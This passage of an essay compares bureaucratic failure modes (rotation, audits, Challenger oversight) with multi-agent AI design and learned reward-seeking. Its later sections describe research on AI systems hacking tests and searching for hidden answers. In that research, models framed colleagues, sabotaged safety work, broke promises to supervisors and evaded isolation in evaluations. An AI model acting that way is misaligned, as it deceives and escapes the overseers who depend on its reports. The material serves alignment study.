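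The loan officers' careers explain why rotation worked. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms. If she kept quiet and her successor exposed the problem, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. The successor lost nothing by reporting bad news within six months of taking over, because nobody could blame her for the loan. Rotation therefore gave the bank a second review by someone with no stake in the first officer's record.

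With rotation, the bank also loses what the outgoing officer knows about her customers. Hertzberg and colleagues mention this drawback but don't measure it, and their method can't show whether two years or five would have been better than three. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, identify another problem when two officers handle the same loan in turn. If the important information is a matter of judgment that nobody can verify, the bank can't tell which officer to blame for a failure. Both then have less reason to work hard, and the study's data on individual loans show that rotation can make performance worse in such conditions. The Argentine bank was less exposed to this problem because a successor who found that a firm was in trouble could usually demonstrate it.

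Rotating staff to prevent cosy relationships can also strengthen the group that management finds hardest to check, because the people who rotate lose expertise and power shifts to those who stay. If the French tobacco monopoly had rotated its supervisors every three years but not its maintenance men, the supervisors would have known even less about the machines.

Germany's federal government adopted staff rotation to make bribery harder. A bribe is an agreement that no court will enforce, so both sides have to trust each other, and that trust takes time to build. Abbink (2004), in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, tested this in a laboratory by pairing participants who played firms with others who played officials. In one version the pairs stayed together, and in the other he re-matched them at random every round. Re-matching reduced the size of the bribes and the number of wasteful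 decisions officials made in return.

Later experiments broadly agree, though who changed their behaviour varied. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials from both countries were less likely to return the favour after taking a stranger's bribe, and German participants in the role of firms offered fewer and smaller bribes as a result. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), firms offered bribes just as often, but officials accepted fewer.

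These games isolate the mechanism well, but they exaggerate rotation. In Abbink's version, a firm and an official played one round together before he matched them with new partners. A real official who stays in a post for several years has plenty of time to learn whom he can trust.

### A union with two parties

The International Typographical Union, a printers' union, escaped Michels's iron law of oligarchy. It had two organized parties, the Progressives and the Independents, which regularly voted each other out of office. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman tried to explain this in *Union Democracy* (1956), using the union's history and interviews with members in New York.

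Much of their explanation concerns life outside the union's offices. Many printers worked at night, which made it hard to keep up friendships with people in other trades, so they spent their free time together and formed many clubs. The clubs gave ambitious members practice at running things and a following that they didn't owe to the union's leaders. The large local branches also guarded their independence. And because printers earned decent wages and union officials didn't earn much more, an official who lost an election could go back to his trade without ruin, whereas Michels's German officials had much more to lose.

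The account convincingly describes what kept opposition alive in this union, but it has serious limits as evidence for a safeguard. Lipset, Trow and Coleman chose the union because it was unusual, and no one can test what would have happened without the clubs. They showed that members could remove their leaders, but not that the union served its members better than other unions served theirs. They don't estimate how much time the rivalry took up or how many quarrels it caused. It is also unclear how an organization would copy the arrangement, since nobody designed it.

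The audit experiments offer some indirect support. Olken's audits seem to have worked best where the village head soon had to face the voters, and in Brazil the findings went to prosecutors as well as to the public. For an audit to work, somebody outside the leader's control has to be able to use its findings. That could be a rival party, though a court or a regulator may do just as well.

### Safety staff who depended on the people they checked

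Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA had several bodies responsible for catching dangerous decisions. The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined them in a 1990 article, "Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control". The internal safety units had engineers who understood the shuttle, but the units relied on NASA for their budgets, staff and authority, and NASA had cut all three. An outside advisory panel was more independent, but it worked part-time and learned about problems mainly from what NASA chose to show it.

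The presidential commission on the Challenger accident described NASA's safety program as silent. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the shuttle's rockets, the head of quality assurance reported to the director in charge of developing the hardware. On a call the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued that the cold might stop the rubber seals in the joints from working. Nobody had thought to invite the safety staff to that call.

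The commission recommended that NASA's safety staff have their own budget and report directly to the agency's leadership. The comparison with Gujarat supports this, since auditors there became much more honest when the plant no longer controlled their pay. But Vaughan's later book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), suggests that such independence might not have been enough. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights, and each time the engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable. After several such decisions, damage that had once alarmed them looked normal, which Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. The safety staff relied on those engineers' data and largely accepted their conclusion.

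This is a harder problem than the one in Gujarat. An auditor there who falsified a reading knew, or could easily have known, that the chimney was dirty, and needed only a reason to report it. NASA's safety staff could have had every reason to speak up and still have seen nothing to report. A checker in that position needs evidence that doesn't come from the people being checked. The engineering colleges in Gujarat took their own samples, and the incoming loan officer in Argentina reassessed the customer. Even independent evidence may not be enough when, as with the seals, the measurements are clear and people disagree about what they mean. Vaughan studied a single case in great detail after a disaster, so her work can show how independence might fail to help, but not how often it does.

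Checks can also fail by examining the wrong thing. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that this had become common in Britain, where audit spread in the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. An auditor who can't judge whether doctors treat patients well can still check whether the hospital has a procedure for reviewing treatment and whether the forms are complete, so the hospital puts effort into procedures that are easy to audit. Power called such audits rituals of verification because they reassure people without telling them much about the work. When a scandal reveals that one has failed, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

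Power's audit rituals resemble what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, the separation of formal rules from real work, but he showed how inspection itself could become a formality. He drew mainly on policy documents and other scholars' studies and didn't measure how much auditing was only a formality, so his book is better evidence that this can happen than that it happens in most audits.

Olken's data offer a small test of Power's argument. The Indonesian auditors' complaints about ledgers and receipts seem to be the kind of thing Power had in mind. Yet in villages that scored one standard deviation better on this paperwork, the share of money missing was about 5.5 percentage points lower, while the auditors' scores for the physical condition of the road showed no clear relationship with theft. The paperwork was therefore informative, at least in an audit that most villages had little experience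 of. If the same audits had continued for years, officials would have had good reason to learn to keep tidy ledgers, since that is much easier than giving up a quarter of the road budget. It would have been much harder for them to fake the gravel in Olken's core samples.

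## What must an AI component be like for these mechanisms to apply?

Merton's clerk had a pension to protect, and Crozier's maintenance men had machines that only they could repair. A subagent has no pension, and a coordinator can replace it in seconds. Whether the human record tells us anything about AI systems depends on which features of these people and their offices produced the failures, and on whether any AI component shares them. Six conditions recur in the human cases:

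- Someone gives the part a task, or scores it by a measure, that is narrower than the purpose of the whole.
- The part has an objective that lasts beyond a single job.
- It has information that the rest of the system lacks.
- It controls something that the rest of the system needs.
- It can bargain with other parts.
- Correction is weak, so nobody notices the drift and reverses it in time.

Every mechanism needs weak correction, but they differ in what else they need.

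| Mechanism | What it needs besides weak correction |
|---|---|
| Rules become ends | Narrow task, lasting objective |
| Metric fixation | Narrow measure, private information |
| Sub-goal identification | Narrow task, lasting objective |
| Power over what others need | Lasting objective, private information, control |
| Budget growth | Lasting objective, private information, control |
| Alliance with outsiders | Lasting objective, control |
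| Hidden agreements | Private information, bargaining |
| Entrenched leadership | Lasting objective, private information, control |

Metric fixation requires very little of an AI component. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker only has to respond to the bonus, and the employer can't see the work she neglects. Most routes to capture also require the component to have an aim of its own and some power over the other components. The table omits Gouldner's circle of distrust because it depends on resentment, which none of the six conditions provides.

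### Tools, subagents and learned modules

Almost every component has a narrow task, because components exist to divide the work. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) retells Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One adds the parts in a single sequence and must start again after any interruption. The other builds stable units of ten and then joins them. If the risk of interruption is 1% for each part, the chance of placing 1,000 in a row is about 1 in 23,000, while the chance of finishing a unit of ten is about 90%. Waites compares a model's limited context window to the limited attention of March and Simon's managers. Both limits are reasons to divide a long job into units.

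The unit's goal then differs from the goal of the whole. *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an essay from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes a house-building agent that creates a sub-agent for the stairs. A sub-agent that cares only about stairs may spoil the house, but giving it the whole goal of building a house doesn't make the problem any smaller. David Manheim replied that this difficulty doesn't depend on how clever the part is, because no part can solve a problem that nobody has fully explained to it.

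Tools meet the fewest of the other conditions. A search program may be the system's only source of some information, and a model that calls it usually can't tell which pages it left out. But an ordinary tool does nothing between calls and can't make a deal. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI components as services and points out that fixed functions, such as a program that translates sentences, "cannot negotiate". The company that supplies a tool can have a lasting objective, though. If a shopping assistant relies on one search service, and that service favours sellers who pay for placement, the assistant's advice will shift toward those sellers. The interest behind the shift would be outside the system, as the farm groups were outside the TVA.

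The commenter nostalgebraist, replying to Demski and Garrabrant, thought that engineers can often prevent harm by limiting what a component can output. The commenter had worked on a model that only chose which items to show a user, and thought that even a superhuman intelligence in its place couldn't have done much damage. That seems right for a list of films, but the harm a component can do through a limited output depends on what people use that output to decide. In Tirole's model, the supervisor can only hide proof, but can still leave the owner with a false belief.

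A subagent has a narrow task, its own context and a result that the coordinator is waiting for. Its objective usually ends with the task, but the model it runs on remains. If training gave the model a tendency to declare work finished too early, every subagent that runs on it will have that tendency, and starting a new one won't remove it. Developers can also make an objective last beyond the task by letting subagents keep notes between tasks.

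AI components must be able to communicate to bargain, and developers can try to prevent this but don't always succeed. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations found an unauthorized way to communicate and began dividing tasks among themselves.

Learned modules are harder to classify because nobody wrote down what they do. Their narrow measure is the training signal, and what they have learned stays in the network until someone retrains it. It is a separate question whether what they have learned ever amounts to an objective, as it would in the extreme case of an inner optimizer. A reward model also has a great deal of control because its scores shape another model during training. It can't bargain while it stays fixed, but the other model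 may learn to exploit its errors. The outcome could resemble the collusion between supervisor and worker that Tirole describes, but without any agreement.

The MIRI essay suggests that parts designed entirely by people, and subgoals an AI sets explicitly, may not be very hard to align. Parts that developers find by trial and error are harder, because the search keeps whatever scores well on the examples it checks. The essay also warns against designs that work only while the parts are about equally powerful. A coordinator running on a small model may be no better able to check an expert subagent's work than Crozier's supervisors were to check a repair.

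### Do the parts have to be agents?

Several of the conditions assume that a component can have an objective. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) discusses systems where it helps to treat both the whole and its parts as agents. A corporation is a plausible example, while a random crowd is probably easier to predict by considering the people in it. Kulveit thinks AI safety badly needs mathematics for such two-layer systems. A sceptic can reply that the components of an AI system may differ in abilities and tendencies without pursuing anything, in which case calling them subagents with goals adds little.

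Drexler doubted more broadly that an advanced AI has to be an individual that exists continuously, learns from its own experience and pursues goals in the world. He argued that these common assumptions come from biology, and that a service can start on demand, do a bounded task and stop. He still expected perverse interactions among services to be routine, and he called the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviour a real concern.

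In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler applied the idea to language models, which he described as generators of plans rather than goal-seeking agents. People would supply goals as prompts, separate critics would help select a plan, and other components would carry it out within a set time and budget. This describes a tool better than today's subagents, which choose one action after another until the task is done. One reader objected that even mostly aligned components would face strong pressure to get larger budgets, which is close to Niskanen's argument. Another answered that deception leaves a record and that people will stop using a model once they catch it deceiving them, though this works only if someone reads the record.

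Even a component that pursues a subgoal may pursue it moderately. Rohin Shah, also replying to Demski and Garrabrant, observed that when he writes a post, he tries to write a good one without thinking much about his larger goals, yet he doesn't recheck every word. Perhaps his goal has a built-in time limit, or he uses only familiar methods.

In the same discussion, Garrabrant described a belief-forming part that slightly distorts its reports so that other parts give it more control, then uses that control to make the world more predictable. He called this scenario "pretty unrealistic". He thought a system was much more likely to go off in a random direction than to fall under the control of a part that still pursued exactly what its programmers had specified. If he is right, an observer who looks only for parts that take over to pursue their official task will miss most of the failures.

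*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) takes the possibility of lasting objectives much more seriously, arguing that capable models can acquire stable internal goals that their developers never intended. Part of its evidence is that when researchers ask models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, larger models' choices are more consistent with each other, as if the models ranked every outcome on one scale. This is only weak support for the condition in the list above, because a model can answer a questionnaire consistently without pursuing any goal from one task to the next.

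The argument about agency matters most for capture. Metric fixation requires only something that changes in response to a score, and even a passive module does that during training.

### How officials and components differ

Some causes that sociologists found in people have no obvious counterpart in components, which don't earn salaries, wait for promotion or defend their craft against outsiders. A developer can reset a component after every task, log what it does, and run it again with one thing changed. Waites adds that code can enforce limits that an office can only ask people to respect. A bank forbids its advisers to talk to its traders, and a journal asks reviewers not to find out who wrote a paper, but both rules depend on people complying. An AI agent without access to a file can't read it, whatever its instructions. But such limits hold only if the code has no gaps, and the agents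 in OpenAI's evaluations found one.

Rotation worked in the Argentine bank because a loan officer's career suffered if her successor exposed a bad loan. A component without a career does not face that penalty. Törnberg notes that operators can copy agents, replace them or run them under changing identities, which makes reputation a weaker reason to behave well and sanctions harder to enforce.

Components can respond to payoffs even though nobody pays them. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) had language models decide who should handle a confidential file. Sending it to a specialist at another organization had a payoff of 10, but this was allowed only with approval or, in some cases, after authorized sanitization. Handling it internally had a payoff between 2 and 10. When the internal payoff was 10, models that had no information about the restriction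 never sent the file out improperly. When it was 2, they did so in 20.8% of episodes, although a route with approval had a payoff of 9. Because these models hadn't been given the rule, the result shows sensitivity to payoffs, not dishonesty. Briefly stating the rule reduced violations across all payoff levels from 12.0% to 7.0%.

In other respects, AI components seem more prone to goal displacement than officials. A Chicago teacher faced the test once a year, and most teachers probably never considered changing the answers. Training scores a model's attempts far more often and can reinforce tricks that no person had thought of. Conscience and fear of being caught presumably restrained many teachers. Training provides no similar restraint unless the grader's score penalizes cheating or earlier training has already taught the model not to cheat.

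Components also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five reviewers each miss a certain kind of fault 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five may miss it 20% of the time, as often as a single reviewer would. This is why Törnberg warns that agreement among agents may provide little independent evidence.

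Components also act faster than people can check their work. The agents in the OpenAI incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent two minutes on each would need over 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A complete log is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, unless other software can pick out the parts worth reading.

### Is a bureaucracy a fair guide?

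Waites thinks developers should use organization theory as a design guide. Institutions get reliable results from unreliable people by separating duties and having some people check others. He argues that AI systems can work the same way, without assuming that each model is trustworthy. His evidence comes from his own document-writing system, which used a single model family and had no controlled comparison. Pierucci and colleagues also want to govern groups of agents from outside, with explicit norms, monitoring while the agents work, and prizes and sanctions that make compliance the best choice. That requires agents that respond to such incentives as intended. Abdullah X's results suggest that models respond to stated payoffs, but they don't suggest that a sanction would deter an instance that is about to end.

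Törnberg draws on much of the same theory to derive seven principles, including separating the production of work from its evaluation and keeping decisions open to appeal. But he treats them as hypotheses, because agents may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways. This seems the safer position, since the human evidence often depended on the setting, but it gives less help to developers who have to choose a design now.

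A related dispute concerns teams made up of copies of the same model. Optimists point out that economic theories of the firm attribute much of firms' inefficiency to people wanting different things. Copies that all try to do the assigned task would have fewer conflicts. A developer could also work out a good procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas a ministry has to train each clerk.

Pessimists reply that most bureaucrats are already decent people trying to help. Colleagues who agree on the goal still struggle to judge how much of a burden a request will put on someone else, or whose work made a project succeed. Large teams also filter messages. Suppose one subagent among thousands reports that the user urgently needs to know something. If the claim is persuasive, each level may pass it upward whether or not it is true, and the coordinator ends up with the most persuasive messages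 instead of the most accurate ones, even if no one on the team intends this.

A 2018 experiment with human programmers gives the pessimists some support. Each person spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed the code to someone who hadn't seen it before. The relay teams solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. These were different people with little chance to agree on a method beforehand, so copies of an AI with a well-rehearsed procedure might do considerably better.

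*Embedded Agency* (2019), a longer treatment of the problem in the MIRI essay, points out that an agent able to delegate to copies of itself also faces a separate danger, because it has a lot of computing power. It could use that power for a brute-force search and end up with a solution that scores well but isn't good.

The two sides are partly arguing about different mechanisms. The problems with Niskanen's bureau chief and Tirole's bribed supervisor arise only when their interests differ from the principal's, so copies that share the principal's goal should avoid them. The problem with March and Simon's managers requires only different work and different reports, which copies have as soon as a coordinator divides the task. The sepsis teams consisted entirely of copies, and those using the most capable model still did much worse than a single agent. If the copies share a goal that isn't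 the principal's, their similarity could make things worse. Abbink's bribes depended on trust that took time to build, but two copies of a model might be able to predict each other from the start.

### Predictions that experiments could test

Törnberg proposes running matched populations of agents under different rules. Abdullah X's study follows a similar pattern on a small scale, keeping the models and tasks fixed while changing the rules and payoffs around them. If the human mechanisms carry over, experiments of this kind should find the following:

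- Models trained with a penalty for departing from a rule will apply it more often in cases where it plainly defeats its stated purpose, even when they could easily refer the case to someone else. This follows Blau's explanation of rigidity more than Merton's.
- Training on a score for one of two tasks will harm performance on the other when they compete for the same effort, and improve it when skill at one helps with the other, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula implies.
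- After a long session on one department's work, a model that reads a case study of a troubled company will name that department's problem as the most important more often than a fresh copy does. Clearing its context will remove the difference.
- A system's decisions will shift toward a subagent's assigned concern when that subagent is the only source of some necessary information, and shift back when the coordinator can get the same information elsewhere.
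- Subagents that can request computing time, and whose true costs the coordinator can't observe, will ask for more than the work needs. The excess will shrink if a rival can offer to do the same job. Drexler's account suggests that components with firmly bounded tasks will show no such excess.
- A subagent that depends on one outside company's data will favour that company even in decisions where the data play no part, much as the TVA's agricultural staff influenced policy on land around the reservoirs.
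- Reviewers will approve more faulty work from a coder they deal with repeatedly, and can remember, than from coders newly assigned each round. Where all of them run on the same model, changing partners will help less.
- When a better candidate is available, a coordinator that writes the team's only shared record will keep its position more often than one whose record a separate component maintains.

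## Do learned modules come to pursue the measure instead of the purpose?

Learned modules are more exposed to metric fixation than any other component, because training strengthens whatever scores well. A module may learn tricks that fool the grader, and it may also learn a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. Researchers now have good evidence that both happen. They have much less evidence for the danger people often picture, in which a part inside a network has its own goal and competes with the rest for control.

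### Conflict inside one agent

The picture of competing parts comes mainly from theory. MIRI's essay on subsystem alignment describes an agent with one part that forms beliefs, aiming only at accuracy, and another that acts and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable, it may find that fooling the belief-forming part is easier than succeeding. A cleaning robot built this way might cover its own camera so that it no longer detects any dirt. Rohin Shah, commenting on Demski and Garrabrant's post, thought the bigger flaw was that the belief-forming part can't observe the agent's actions, and so wouldn't know that the camera had been covered.

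The design is unrealistic, but it isolates a real difficulty. A part can satisfy the rest of the system by doing its job or by making the rest believe that it has, and a score based on those beliefs doesn't distinguish between the two.

*Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent that cares only about making money. The sub-agent might suggest plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world. The agent in this example knows it created a sub-agent, but training could produce something similar by accident, because it searches through a vast number of possible networks, some of which may pursue goals themselves.

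Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examined this possibility in detail in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the optimizer was the person who designed it, because the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Training is also an optimizer, and the network it produces may or may not be one. If the network is one, they call it a mesa-optimizer (plainly, an inner optimizer).

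One of their arguments for expecting inner optimizers concerns variety. Suppose training can apply a total amount of effort P, and the network will face N kinds of situation that each need different behaviour. Training can tune the behaviour for each situation separately, or it can spend f(x) of its effort on building a general ability to search, which then contributes x in every situation. Each situation receives

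(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is √x. With two kinds of situation, the best x is 1, and separate tuning supplies nearly all of the total of 500.5. With 60 kinds, the best x is 900, and the inner optimizer supplies 30 of a total of about 31.7. Separate tuning alone would have supplied only 16.7. Hubinger and colleagues stress that this is a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it suggests that an assistant that has to handle almost any request is more likely than a spam filter to contain an inner optimizer.

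The inner optimizer's objective only has to agree with the grader on the training tasks. For example, an agent might be trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. Going to the door and going to red things earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either objective. If the agent has learned to seek red things and then enters a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may navigate skilfully to a red chair instead of the door.

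Hubinger and colleagues add that an inner optimizer is the network itself, not a subagent inside it. They also thought that the AI systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous inner optimizers.

### How a score produces a module that tracks the score

A module can come to track its score without being an optimizer. Suppose developers train a coding model on 100 tasks and reward any program that passes the tests. On 60 tasks, the model can write a correct program. On another 10 it can't, but the tests have a loophole, such as accepting a program that quits before the tests run.

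A network that does what the user wants passes 60 tasks, while one that makes the tests pass by any means passes 70. Both pass the 60 tasks that can be solved without a loophole, so only the other ten give the second network an advantage in training. Whenever the model happens to find a loophole and passes, the training algorithm strengthens the computation that led to it.

At first, the network may learn a narrow trick that exploits a loophole in one kind of test. But if the loopholes differ from task to task, it would need a separate trick for each. A network that can work out what the grader checks can exploit all of them, which is the argument from variety again. The network doesn't have to want a high score at any point for this to happen.

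The algorithm can strengthen the use of a loophole only if the tests have one and the model happens to find it. Hard tasks make finding one more likely because legitimate attempts keep failing.

### What happens to the things the score leaves out

Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker dropped the unmeasured task as soon as the measured one earned a bonus. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a related result for machines in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several features of the world and always prefer more of each. But every feature uses some of a shared resource, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The machine's proxy includes only some of the features. If the machine improves the proxy until it settles at the best attainable score, every feature outside the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value.

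To prove this, suppose the machine has reached its best score while some omitted feature is still above its minimum. The machine could reduce that feature slightly and use the freed resources on a feature that counts toward the score. This would raise the score, so it could not have been the best.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and no value can fall below zero. Suppose the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. As the system raises those two equally and lowers the other two, the total peaks at 20, when all four values are 5. The system then continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The proxy has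 risen the whole way, from 2 to 14.1, but the true total has ended at 14.1, lower than at the start.

Losing the omitted features isn't always disastrous, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a condition under which optimizing the proxy can do any amount of damage, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough. The condition, compactness, roughly means that nobody can push any feature up or down without limit while staying within the available resources and keeping total value above a given level.

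In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth accepts the first result but argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because an omitted feature may not be able to fall far. If the recommendation system had started at 1, 1, 5 and 5, the same final state would have been an improvement, from 12 to 14.1. It is too strong because it excludes any scale of value with a worst possible outcome, and a proxy can clearly do harm on such a scale.

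Neth suggests a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every attainable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Then fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The English eye hospital would meet this condition if no number of prompt first appointments could make up for abandoning follow-up care completely.

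Neth's version seems the better account, but both versions describe only the end point of optimization, and a real training run may stop long before that. The model also excludes cases where improving one feature makes another easier to improve, as when teaching basic skills helps with more advanced ones. So the theorems show that an incomplete proxy can be harmful, but not that today's training has gone far enough for the harm to occur.

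Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose to keep changing the proxy. They prove that this can work if the proxy always includes the features that currently matter most and least per unit of resource, while the others stay fixed. Neth objects that anyone who could measure all of that wouldn't need a proxy. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse and building a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, but it requires only some check on quality that is independent of the score.

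### Coins, X-rays and reward models

A well-known real counterpart to the red-door problem is a game-playing agent that Lauro Langosco and colleagues described in 2022. The agent earned its reward by collecting a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a program for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to recognize which hospital took the X-ray.

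The coin game's reward was correct, but the training levels never separated the coin from the right-hand side. With a reward model, the reward itself can also be wrong, because the score only predicts what people would like. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing against a reward model. The score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined, much as in the recommendation example. Habits that raised the score spread to most responses, and even to the models' written reasoning, which the reward model didn't score.

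Baldo and colleagues then had a language model read samples of the work during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. The penalties allowed longer training and better results. They still helped after the reward model was retrained on the habits the team had found, which suggests that correcting a measure once isn't enough. The federal job-training agency learned the same thing about its employment figures.

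Developers increasingly use rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests. These rewards stay reliable for longer, but models exploit them too. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading coding models hard problems in an environment where they had no way to find the answer. Nearly every model looked for it anyway. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, then the raw files of the version-control system, then the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems.

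Gui attributes the behaviour to training environments that leaked their answers. That is plausible, since a habit rewarded in training could easily persist where it no longer helps. But a sensible programmer would also check whether someone had already fixed a bug, so searching the project's history is weaker evidence of cheating than searching for hidden tests.

### When reward hacking spreads

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could lead to much wider misbehaviour. They taught a model about certain hacks, either in its instructions or by training it on synthetic documents, which are invented articles and papers. The model then practised on coding tasks that were open to those hacks and came from Anthropic's real training. One hack ended the program with a success signal before any test ran, and another altered the test report to read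 "passed". *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to hack also cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

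Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that only a hack could pass. The models that learned to hack ended up doing so almost every time, and they also behaved worse on unrelated evaluations. In one evaluation, the model is a trading assistant that learns its firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it has the opportunity to frame one. Models that never learned to hack did not behave worse, and inoculated models scored about as well as those models.

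The UK AI Security Institute's results were less consistent. Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of the models readily learned to hack when their instructions described the hacks, but misbehaviour rose on some tests and hardly at all on others. One of the worst models framed a colleague in 65% of trials, yet tried to disrupt a monitoring system in only 4% and gave bad answers to questions about its aims in 5.5%. Jose and Stastny note that this group found no measurable benefit from inoculation. So hacking can spread into other misconduct, but how far depends heavily on the model and the test.

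When inoculation works, it is evidence about what causes the wider misbehaviour. Inoculated models still learn to hack, so they pursue the measure too. If the wider misbehaviour came from a module that had adopted the score as its goal, a sentence permitting the hacking shouldn't remove the misbehaviour and leave the hacking in place. It seems more likely that a model trained to hack against its developers' wishes also learns to act like the sort of agent that defies them. Similarly, a teacher who secretly changes her pupils' answers learns that she is willing to cheat, which a colleague doesn't learn when the school asks her to test the answer sheets for weaknesses.

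Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance. Before the coding practice, they trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to praise hacking and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it behaved worse than models that had never read the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated view of a practice is evidently a poor guide to what it will learn from engaging in it. The remedies that do seem to work also call for caution, because *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it.

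Prior training in good conduct doesn't reliably prevent hacking either. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. They then trained these models on coding tasks that rewarded hacking. The same coding training raised the original model's hack rate from 3% to 38% on one set of new tasks, and the models with the constitution also learned to hack. They still hacked less than the original model on written tasks unlike those used in the coding training. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference.

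In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Halfway through, the models with the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model, but by the end the rates were about the same. The models with the constitution began 92% of their harmful answers by arguing that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade knife was only a small weapon, compared with 34% for the original model. Merton's officials kept applying a rule after it had stopped serving its purpose, whereas these models still acknowledged the rule but interpreted it so narrowly that it allowed the answers that earned the reward.

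### Do models follow the grader itself?

A model that hacks may have learned only a few tricks. To find out whether it follows the grader more generally, researchers need cases where the grader rewards something other than what the developers want, because otherwise a model that obeys the developers and one that follows the grader act alike.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created such cases by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. In one set, OpenAI's grader favoured a compact way of writing lists in Python, while users favoured ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. A model that follows only users' preferences should write loops after training on the first set and use the compact form after training on the second. A model that follows the grader should do the opposite.

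They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew over the run. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership or European law, the models' preferences changed comparatively little, so later versions weren't simply more suggestible.

In a second experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

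| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often without documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended on what it believed earned reward. A test involving the falsification of regulatory reports gave a similar result.

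Training a model to hack also made it follow the grader's preferences on choices unrelated to hacking. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack, the average shift toward the grader's preference between compact lists and loops rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

This is the best evidence so far that training on a score can teach a model to pursue the score, but it has limits. The o3 versions had no safety training, so they may differ a good deal from the models the public uses. The growth over the run was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. The method also doesn't distinguish between a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

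### Losing the goal during a long task

A means can also replace an end after training, when an agent departs from its goal during one long task even though its weights don't change. Researchers call this goal drift.

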